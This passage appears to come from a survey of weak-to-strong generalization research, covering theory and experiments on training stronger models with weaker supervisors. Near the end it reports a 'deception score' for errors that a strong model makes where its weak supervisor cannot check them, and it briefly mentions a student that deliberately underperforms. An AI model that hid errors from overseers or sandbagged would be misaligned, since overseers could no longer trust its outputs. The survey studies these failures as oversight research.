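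Misfit alone doesn't prove that the student has improved, because a student that disagrees with its supervisor may be dropping correct answers rather than errors. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the misfit matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when they pretrained both networks on very little data, because the larger network then learned the poorer representation. The bound guarantees improvement only if the student can represent the truth.

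If it can't, the student has an error of its own that no labels can remove. If this error were 2 in the earlier example, the student's total error would be 3 or 6 instead of 1 or 4, and 6 is worse than its supervisor's 5.

Language models usually predict probabilities rather than minimise squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. When the set of functions a student can learn isn't convex, the paper proves a similar result for weighted mixtures of $k$ models, with an extra error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

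### Choosing among several supervisors

Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that picking the most accurate of several possible supervisors, or giving the more accurate ones more weight, can be a poor choice, because only the errors that pass through to the student matter.

Take two supervisors whose errors are unrelated:

| | Error the student drops | Error the student learns | Total |
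|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Supervisor B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

B is more accurate, but A trains the better student. Averaging their labels is better still. The most accurate mixture weights A at 3/8 and B at 5/8, and a student trained on it has an error of 0.92. The best mixture for training the student weights A at 2/3 and B at 1/3, which lowers the error to 0.67. Li and Cai proved that the most accurate mixture can give the student arbitrarily many times the error of the best mixture, excluding the error that no labels can remove.

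Their results assume squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, such as a linear layer on a frozen network. Training such a student on a mixture of labels gives the same result as training one student per supervisor and averaging the students' predictions.

#### Why unlabelled data can't settle the choice

It would be convenient to find the best supervisor by running all of them on a large set of unlabelled examples and comparing their answers. Li and Cai constructed a case where this can't work. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1. The student can represent only combinations of $u$ and $z$. The supervisors predict

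$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

The true answer is either $\tfrac12 u + v$ or exactly the opposite. The inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the trained students are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can tell them apart. But the errors are very different:

| Squared error | Truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12 u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
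| Student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Without true labels, anyone who picks a single supervisor could end up with the student whose error is 8.25 instead of 4.25. An equal mixture is much safer here because its error is 2.25 in both cases, compared with 2 for the best mixture.

The table also shows why improvement over the supervisor is a bad criterion for choosing a supervisor. If the truth is $\tfrac12 u + v$, the student trained on supervisor 2 beats its supervisor by 3 points. The student trained on supervisor 1 falls 1 point short of its supervisor but is still far more accurate than the other student. A high PGR can likewise come from a poor supervisor that left much room for improvement.

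Comparing supervisors with each other shows only where they disagree. If they all make the same error, neither the comparison nor the unlabelled data can reveal it.

#### What a few clean labels add

Some true labels, which Li and Cai call anchors, can settle the choice, and the number required depends on the number of supervisors rather than the size of the student. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ clean labels, they give a method whose student has an expected error at most

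$$\frac{v^2 (m-1)}{n}$$

above that of the best mixture, where $v^2$ is the largest average squared label for any input. With five supervisors, 100 clean labels and $v^2 = 1$, the excess is at most 0.04.

The number of clean labels needed to tell whether a student beats its supervisor grows with the inverse square of the difference between them, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels. In a simulation, judging 256 comparisons at once took about 100 labels when they were all copies of one comparison and 749 when they were independent.

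Randomly chosen clean labels can also miss rare kinds of input. If one kind makes up 1% of the data, there is a 37% chance that 100 random examples include none of it.

With enough clean labels, a developer could train the student on those and drop the weak supervisors. Li and Cai estimate when this becomes the better choice in a simple case with normally distributed data. Suppose the target takes about 50 independent patterns to describe, the labels have a noise variance of 1, and the best mixture of five supervisors leaves an error of 0.1 that better labels could remove. Choosing a mixture is then better than training on clean labels alone only up to around 460 clean labels. Using the clean labels to correct the student as well might raise that limit.

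All of Li and Cai's experiments used synthetic data. In one group of simulated supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai don't claim that language models' errors resemble either kind. Tao and Li found that labels from a 125M model sometimes worked better than GPT-4's, which fits the idea that accuracy and value can differ, but those supervisors had also been trained differently.

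### Similar examples with correct labels

The misfit bound guarantees no improvement when a student is flexible enough to represent the supervisor's function exactly, because such a student would have no misfit. Fully fine-tuned language models can fit almost any set of labels, yet the larger students did better on Burns and colleagues' language tasks. Something other than limited capacity must keep them from copying every error.

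*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proposes that correctly labelled examples can override the wrong labels on similar ones. Suppose a supervisor labels one film review wrongly but labels several paraphrases of it correctly. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't fit the wrong label without also mislabelling some of the paraphrases.

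This requires the student to be robust, meaning that it usually gives neighbouring examples the same answer. The wrongly labelled examples must also have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property that Lang and colleagues call expansion and measure with a number $c$. If the student gets some share of the correctly labelled examples right, at least $c$ times that share of the wrongly labelled examples must have a neighbour among those it gets right.

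For example, suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of examples, $c$ is 0.8, and the student is perfectly robust. If the student gets 90% of the correctly labelled examples right, at least 72% of the wrongly labelled ones have a neighbour that it gets right. Because the student is robust, it gets those right too. Its overall error is at most $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 28\% = 13.6\%$, lower than the supervisor's 20%.

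Lang and colleagues also derived a bound from how often the student disagrees with the weak labels. For a perfectly robust student, and under some further conditions, it is

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate. If the student disagrees with the weak labels exactly as often as they are wrong, the bound guarantees an improvement only when $c$ is above 2/3. A more general version allows students that give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours.

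They tested this on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could learn the same rule and gain nothing. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that gives sentences of similar meaning similar representations. They used paraphrases as neighbours. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs:

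| | Truly negative reviews | Truly positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's error | 11% | 33% |
| Upper limit on the student's error, from the bound | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews the rule didn't label | 16% | 29% |

The bound correctly separated the case where the student improved from the one where it didn't. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews without either word, although none were in its training data. But the test covered only one dataset with two classes. Finding the true value of $c$ would take too much computation, so Lang and colleagues estimated it by retraining the student on random samples and taking the lowest value. The true value could be lower.

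If this account is right, scattered errors should be easier to correct than clustered ones. If a supervisor labels every sarcastic review positive, a sarcastic review's closest neighbours are probably sarcastic too, and so also mislabelled. A robust student would learn this error more reliably. One could test this in language models by removing the correctly labelled paraphrases of mislabelled examples from the training data and checking whether the student corrects fewer errors.

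### Stopping before the student learns the errors

A student that could eventually learn all its supervisor's errors may still learn the task before it learns them. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that this can happen without pretraining. Their models are random-feature networks, which have two layers. The first is random and frozen, and training adjusts only the second. The supervisor is a narrow network trained on true labels as well as its width allows, and the student is a much wider network trained on the supervisor's predictions.

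Such a student learns some patterns faster than others. If it learns pattern $i$ at speed $\psi_i$, then after training for time $t$ it has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$ of that pattern as it appears in the supervisor's labels. It learns broad, simple patterns quickly and fine detail slowly. If the truth consists of fast patterns and the supervisor's errors are mostly slow ones, the student will for a time have learned the truth but not these slow errors.

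In a made-up example, the truth is a single pattern of size 1 with speed 1. The supervisor reproduces it perfectly but adds a wrong pattern with speed 0.01, which gives it a squared error of 0.1:

| Training time | Share of the true pattern learned | Share of the wrong pattern learned | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0003 |
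| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.015 |
| 500 | 100% | 99% | 0.099 |

At time 5 the student is hundreds of times more accurate than its supervisor, but by time 500 it has lost nearly all of that advantage.

A real supervisor in this setting can't reproduce the true pattern perfectly, which limits the improvement. Its squared error is $\varepsilon$, with the true pattern scaled to size 1. Because the supervisor is the best fit its width allows, its output contains the true pattern at strength $1-\varepsilon$, plus unrelated patterns of total squared size $\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$. A student that drops all the unrelated patterns still falls short of the true pattern by $\varepsilon$, so its squared error is $\varepsilon^2$.

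Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can't fall below the order of $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the supervisor's error. A supervisor with an error of 0.01 could therefore train a student with an error of about 0.0001, a hundredfold improvement, while a supervisor with an error of 0.5 could at best train a student with about half its error. In this model, the worse the supervisor, the less its student can improve on it, proportionally. Burns and colleagues' chess results are consistent with this, since students of the smallest supervisors closed almost none of the gap, but the cause may be different.

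Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out what happens at other stopping times. If the truth has a single level of complexity, a well-chosen stopping time brings the error down to the order of $\varepsilon^2$. This result assumes that their simplified formulas match the actual networks, which simulations support but which has not been proved. If the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, there may be no stopping time that suits them all, because by the time the student has learned the complex ones it has also learned many of the supervisor's errors. With unlimited training, the student reproduces its supervisor exactly.

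The best stopping time depends on how complex the truth is, which a developer wouldn't know. Burns and colleagues had the same problem, because they needed true labels to find when their students' accuracy peaked. A small set of clean labels could help a developer choose both the stopping time and the supervisor.

Constraints on the student other than early stopping can also work. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) uses a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and reports that training on a weak supervisor's labels can improve the scaling law, the rate at which error falls as models and datasets grow.

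### Learning features the supervisor lacks

In all these models, the features are fixed in advance, and training on weak labels only changes how the student combines them. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its own features in a simple version of image recognition.

Each example has three patches, two with signals that depend on the label and one with noise. Some signals are easy and others hard, much as a dog's face may be easier to recognise than its tail. A hard signal can appear with a plus or a minus sign, so a linear supervisor's responses to the two versions cancel out. The student is a two-layer network that can learn a separate filter for each sign.

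On examples that contain only hard signals, the supervisor is right half the time. If these make up 20% of the data, the supervisor's error can't fall below 10%. The student can do better because other examples contain both kinds of signal. The supervisor labels those correctly using the easy signal, and the student can learn from them that the hard signal goes with the same label. The proof by Oh and colleagues requires enough of these mixed examples.

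How well the student does depends on the amount of data. When data is scarce, the student fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, by memorising the noise in individual examples. This does little harm if there are enough examples for it to learn the signals as well, but with too few the student does poorly. When data is abundant, the student reaches almost zero error on new examples while it still disagrees with some of the weak labels. In experiments, training it further until it fitted all the weak labels raised its error close to the supervisor's.

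In the scarce-data case, the student agrees with all the weak labels in its training data but corrects some of the supervisor's errors on new examples. Anyone using misfit to predict improvement therefore has to compare the student with the supervisor on new examples.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) studied how weak labels could bring out knowledge from pretraining. The student is a two-layer reward model. The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the input space. Pretraining has narrowed each task's direction to a small subspace, but the student still has to find the direction within it. The supervisor is a small network that has already learned one task.

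The number of examples that guarantees the student will find the right direction grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace. The corresponding number for training the supervisor grows roughly as $d^{p/2}s^{(p-2)/2}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the whole input and $p$ measures how hard the task's pattern is to detect. With $d = 10{,}000$, $s = 100$ and $p = 4$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these formulas give 1,000 examples for the student and 10 billion for the supervisor. Either model might succeed with fewer.

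This explains how a student can learn quickly from weak labels, but not how it surpasses its supervisor. The theorem guarantees only that the student's error will fall to a level that depends partly on the supervisor's errors.

Awano and Suzuki also proved that the student retains what it learned about other tasks if enough of its neurons are devoted to them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward for the target task damages what the student learned about another task when the two tasks have similar directions. But the weakly supervised student also trains mostly on inputs related to the target task and uses a transformed version of the labels, while the other student trains on inputs of every kind. These differences, rather than the weak labels, may explain the advantage. Training on true labels with the same inputs and transformation would be a fairer test.

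### The distance from language models

The misfit bound and Li and Cai's results apply most directly to a linear layer on a frozen network. OpenAI's experiment with AlexNet and DINO used this setup, but for classification. When fine-tuning changes the whole network, the student no longer has a fixed set of directions it can't represent. Li and Cai's shortcut of averaging the trained students fails, even for a linear student, if the developer adjusts the training settings for each set of labels.

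Students in the random-feature models also start out differently from pretrained language models. They begin by predicting zero for everything and learn the task only from their supervisor. A pretrained language model may already be better than its supervisor, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues' 13B student was. In that case, we don't need a theory of how students filter errors to explain why it ends up better. These theories are more useful for explaining how much the student improves on its own starting point.

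All the bounds also average errors over a fixed set of inputs, which suits classification better than reinforcement learning. Even if a large reward model trained on a small one's labels had half the small model's average error, none of these results would put a bound on the damage from over-optimisation.

The predictions about labelling are easier to check on language models. Researchers could train the same student on labels from several equally accurate supervisors and measure how much the results differ. They could also test whether the student's disagreement with its supervisor on new examples rises and falls with the student's improvement. Charikar and colleagues point out that Burns and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Students that disagreed more with their supervisors tended to improve more, and the confidence loss increased both disagreement and accuracy. But this loss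 trains the student towards its own answers, which can also increase disagreement when the supervisor is right.

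## Where weak supervision breaks down

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on, and the student was fully pretrained and was trained for only one goal. When other researchers changed these conditions one at a time, the student often gained less from weak labels and was sometimes less accurate than its supervisor.

### Labels for unfamiliar data

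People will sometimes have to judge work that is both difficult and unfamiliar, such as scans from a machine a radiologist has never used. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* imitated this by training the supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and having it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

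They then used three image collections in which the data changes naturally. AlexNet supervised a student built on DINO, as in OpenAI's image experiment. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Images, and what changed | Supervisor | Student of one supervisor | Student of three, averaged | Student with RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
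| Tissue scans, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, a different period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

With one supervisor, the average PGR was 0.02. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same two models had a PGR of about 0.6.

RAVEN, the remedy that the researchers propose, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. In most of the experiments, the supervisors were copies of one network that had started training from different random settings. Their accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so the choice between them mattered more. The method has three steps:

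1. Have every supervisor label the new data, and find the examples on which they all agree.
2. Train the student on those examples, giving each supervisor equal weight.
3. Switch to all the examples. Alternate between adjusting the weights, so that the supervisors' combined prediction moves closer to the student's, and training the student towards the combined prediction.

Both halves of step 3 reduce the same loss,

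$$\mathrm{CE}\Big(f(x),\; \sum_i \theta_i f_i(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_i \theta_i = 1,$$

where $f$ is the student, $f_i$ is supervisor $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its weight. A supervisor therefore gains weight by agreeing with the student. If the student began with a poor classifier, this would favour whichever supervisor shared its mistakes, and step 2 is meant to prevent that.

The most accurate supervisor usually received the highest weight, even though the method used no true labels. Li and Cai proved that unlabelled data can't always identify the best supervisor, so the method's success probably depends on the student's pretraining having already separated the classes fairly well.

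Averaging three supervisors raised the average PGR on the three image collections from 0.02 to 0.10, and RAVEN raised it to 0.16. More than half of the total gain came from using three supervisors instead of one. The paper describes the increase from 0.10 to 0.16 as a 55% improvement, but most of the gap to the ceiling remained.

Language models did better, and in every text experiment a student trained by a single supervisor still outperformed that supervisor, though sometimes only slightly. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B on product reviews by people whose reviews the supervisor hadn't trained on, and RAVEN raised the PGR from 0.11 to 0.75. The supervisor was only 4 points below the ceiling, so this increase amounts to 2.5 points of accuracy. In another, a supervisor trained on questions from an Indian medical exam labelled questions from an American one for a 70B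 student. That supervisor was almost 11 points below the ceiling, and RAVEN raised the PGR only from 0.18 to 0.19.

RAVEN also helped with preferences. When a 0.5B supervisor trained on helpfulness comparisons labelled harmlessness comparisons for a 7B student, RAVEN raised the PGR from 0.22 to 0.59.

### Spurious correlations

The mix of examples can also change while the subject stays the same. In Waterbirds, a standard image dataset, 95% of the training photographs show waterbirds over water or land birds over land. A model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird, and then it fails on the other 5%, the minority group.

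Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out how the size of the minority group affects the student. Write $\eta_\ell$ for the minority's share of the labelled data that trains the supervisor, $\eta_u$ for its share of the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels, and $\eta_t$ for its share of the test data. Their analysis covers linear models with plenty of unlabelled data. In the simplest case, the two models represent the background in completely different ways, and the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by an amount proportional to

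$$k + m\big[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\big].$$

Here $k$ is the number of background features the supervisor uses, and $m$ measures how clearly those features separate the two groups. A negative result means that the student is worse than its supervisor. With $k = 1$, $m = 20$ and a balanced test ($\eta_t = 0.5$), the formula gives:

| Minority in the supervisor's training data | Minority in the unlabelled data | Student's gain |
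|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 10% | −0.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.0 |

In the second row, no amount of unlabelled data would help. The last row is more surprising because balancing the unlabelled data makes the student worse. The supervisor's estimates are most accurate for the mix of groups it trained on, much as a fitted line is most reliable near the average of its data. If the student can't represent the supervisor's background features, it learns the supervisor's average error over the unlabelled data, which is smallest when that data has the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data.

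Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with five pretrained vision networks on four image datasets, training only the final classifier. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more as the minority's share of the unlabelled data rose. When it had learned from skewed data, students gained most from unlabelled data with the same skew. Trying to correct a biased supervisor by giving it balanced data to label may therefore produce a less accurate student.

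Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that reduces the influence of labels it finds implausible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the weak label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with cross-entropy, this multiplies each label's effect on the student by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, a label to which the student gives a 1% chance has only 4% of its usual effect.

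Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, data and skew, with mean relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. All three exceptions paired a supervisor trained on skewed data with balanced unlabelled data. There, the student was less often confident about minority examples, so selecting confident examples shifted the group mix back towards that of the supervisor's training data. Averaged across the two kinds of mismatch, accuracy on the worst-performing group also rose, with a relative gain of 21% on Waterbirds. The experiments didn't include language models.

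### Students with too little pretraining

Most explanations of weak supervision assume that the student already represents the task in some form. The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that weak supervision can fail when the student's own judgement is too weak. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in pretraining at which weak labels start to work.

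The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were the 1B models from each family. The students learned to predict which of two responses people preferred, in one dataset for helpfulness and in another for harmlessness. Each student's network stayed frozen while a linear layer on top of it trained on 4,000 weak labels. The results are averages over five runs.

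The earliest students failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones improved and then levelled off, though their accuracy fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Yao and colleagues say the effect emerges through a "phase transition", which suggests a sudden change, but they also describe the improvement as progressive. They give Pythia's first 15 checkpoints as an example of failure. These cover only about the first 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints very frequently at the start.

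This experiment shows that a barely trained network makes a poor student, but not that weak labels cause its poor performance. True labels might not have helped much either, since in the paper's theory a student without pretraining fails even with them.

That theory treats the task as finding one direction in a space with $d$ dimensions. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the right one, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. If the pattern is hard enough to detect, a student starting there can't find it with a number of examples proportional to $d$. Pretraining, which the theory models as finding the dominant direction in unlabelled data, gives the student a better start if that direction is relevant to the task. Training then moves the student closer to the right direction until the supervisor's bias stops it.

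Yao and colleagues simulated this with a supervisor whose correlation with the truth was 0.5. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook it. Students that started at 0.7 or above quickly became more accurate, then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level, but they were already better than the supervisor before training. A separate run is more informative because the student started behind the supervisor, with pretraining that had an alignment of only 0.4 with the task. It still overtook the supervisor when the learning rate was neither too low nor too high.

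A linear probe predicted which language model checkpoints would make good students. The probe is a linear classifier trained on a checkpoint's internal activations using true labels. Over the first 50 checkpoints, its accuracy explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, while the checkpoint's evaluation loss explained between 26% and 45%. However, the student was also a linear layer on a frozen network, so the probe was nearly the same model trained on better labels. The probe might predict less well for a student whose whole network changes during training.

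### Models that share mistakes

Pretraining can also give the student the same misconceptions as its supervisor. When both models are wrong in the same way, training on the weak label reinforces the student's mistake. This fits the misfit account, in which the student's gain comes from disagreeing with its supervisor.

Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree often anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA. For multiple-choice questions with $n$ options, it is

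$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would have. The average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer are $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$.

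Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. Their expected agreement is $0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52$. Then $\kappa$ is 0 if they choose the same option 52% of the time and 0.5 if they do so 76% of the time. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement under $\kappa$ but as agreement under error consistency, an older measure.

Goel and colleagues trained student models on labels from weaker supervisors, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor ($p < 0.01$). The researchers attribute this to complementary knowledge: the supervisor has some knowledge the student lacks. But this is a correlation across tasks, and tasks that produce more disagreement may also differ in other ways.

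Similarity between models also distorts scoring. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the effect was stronger for smaller judges. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

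A small reward model from the policy's own family could approve mistakes that both models make, and training could then make those mistakes more common, as in other cases of over-optimisation. A supervisor from another developer may help less than expected, because among the models Goel and colleagues tested, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

### Conflicting goals

Developers usually train a model towards several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and progress on one can undo progress on another. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined where the resulting errors occur. A supervisor might detect errors on questions it can answer, but not on questions that only the student can answer.

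The researchers first trained a larger model on a small model's labels of which of two responses was less harmful. They then repeated the training with a conflicting goal. In one version, an extra term in the loss rewarded the larger model for harmful choices. In a more realistic version, the larger model was also trained on 4,000 comparisons of helpfulness. The experiments used models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, both as reward models and as policies trained on preferences.

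Yang and colleagues measured the damage using the test questions that the student answered correctly without the conflict but incorrectly with it. They counted a question as known to a model if the version trained on true labels gave the right answer a probability above 75%. Their "deception score" is the share of these new errors that fall on questions known to the large model but not to the small one. If 30 of 100 new errors are on such questions, the score is 0.3.

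Such errors appeared in almost all the experiments, and the score rose as the gap between the models widened. Bootstrapping through a medium-sized model lowered the score somewhat.

The score measures where errors fall, not why they occur, so "deception" is too strong a word for it. A wider gap between the models also means more questions that only the larger one can answer, so the score would tend to rise even if the new errors fell at random. Still, a supervisor that checks the student only on questions the supervisor itself understands would miss these errors, whatever their cause.

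Later research has built on this study. Yao and colleagues used its harmlessness task for their checkpoints, and a 2026 proposal to use small models as critics cites the study as a known example of weak supervision failing. Researchers also reported in 2026 that when a student model deliberately underperforms, training it to imitate weak demonstrations before reinforcement learning worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

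### Suggestions instead of verdicts

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose using small models as critics. A critic only has to suggest a useful revision, such as checking a condition that the answer overlooked. It doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right.

They first tested this without any training. A large model answered a question, a small one criticised the answer, and the large one revised it. Phi-4 14B was the large model and Phi-4-mini, with 3.8B parameters, was the critic. The tests were GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and IFEval. The table shows how often at least one of several attempts was correct, in percent:

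| Critique | GPQA, 4 attempts | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 4 attempts | IFEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 74.8 | 83.8 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| A new one for each answer | 77.3 | 90.4 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| One helpful critique, reused | 80.3 | 92.4 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| One random critique, reused | 72.2 | 87.4 | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| One misleading critique, reused | 68.2 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 |

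Jin and colleagues counted a critique as helpful if it had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and as misleading if it had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They then attached the same critique to every answer to the same question. On GPQA with four attempts, results were 6.6 points worse with a misleading critique than with none, and even a random critique did some harm.

On IFEval, misleading critiques still led to much better results than no critique. Much of the gain there may therefore come from giving the model a second chance to follow the instructions, regardless of the critique's content. The paper doesn't report a test in which the model revised its answer without a critique, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the second chance alone.

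Revision also takes more compute, because the large model writes two answers per attempt. Eight attempts with critiques therefore require about as many answers from the large model as 16 without. In that comparison, using critiques still gave higher scores on GPQA (86.4% to 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% to 77.8%). The score was slightly lower with critiques (85.0% to 86.7%) on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, where Qwen3 1.7B criticised Qwen3 8B.

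#### Training on critiques

A model that needs a critic for every answer is slow to use, so Jin and colleagues trained the student to improve without one:

1. The student writes eight answers to each question.
2. The small model criticises each answer.
3. The student revises each answer using the critique.
4. The training program keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.
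5. The student trains to predict, without the critique, what it would have predicted with it.
6. The process repeats with the updated student, whose new mistakes receive new critiques.

Step 5 goes through the student's original answer $y$ one token at a time. At each token, it compares the student's predictions with those of a frozen copy that can also see the critique $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\mid x, c, y_{<t})\big).$$

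For example, if the critique mentions a missing condition, the frozen copy becomes more likely to write tokens that check that condition. Training makes the student more likely to write those tokens without the critique. The student never trains on the small model's own wording, so it doesn't learn to write like the small model.

When Phi-4 14B was trained this way on 2,500 prompts with explicit instructions, its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. The result in science was less stable. Qwen3 4B was trained on 129 questions with critiques from Qwen3 1.7B. Its average accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%, a final gain equivalent to about one more correct answer.

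Misleading critiques did little visible harm during training, presumably because step 4 removed most of them. But that step requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. The small model doesn't provide this information, so it must come from elsewhere, such as an answer key or a program that checks whether the instructions were followed. Jin and colleagues report no results for a student trained directly on that information, so it is unclear how much the critiques added.
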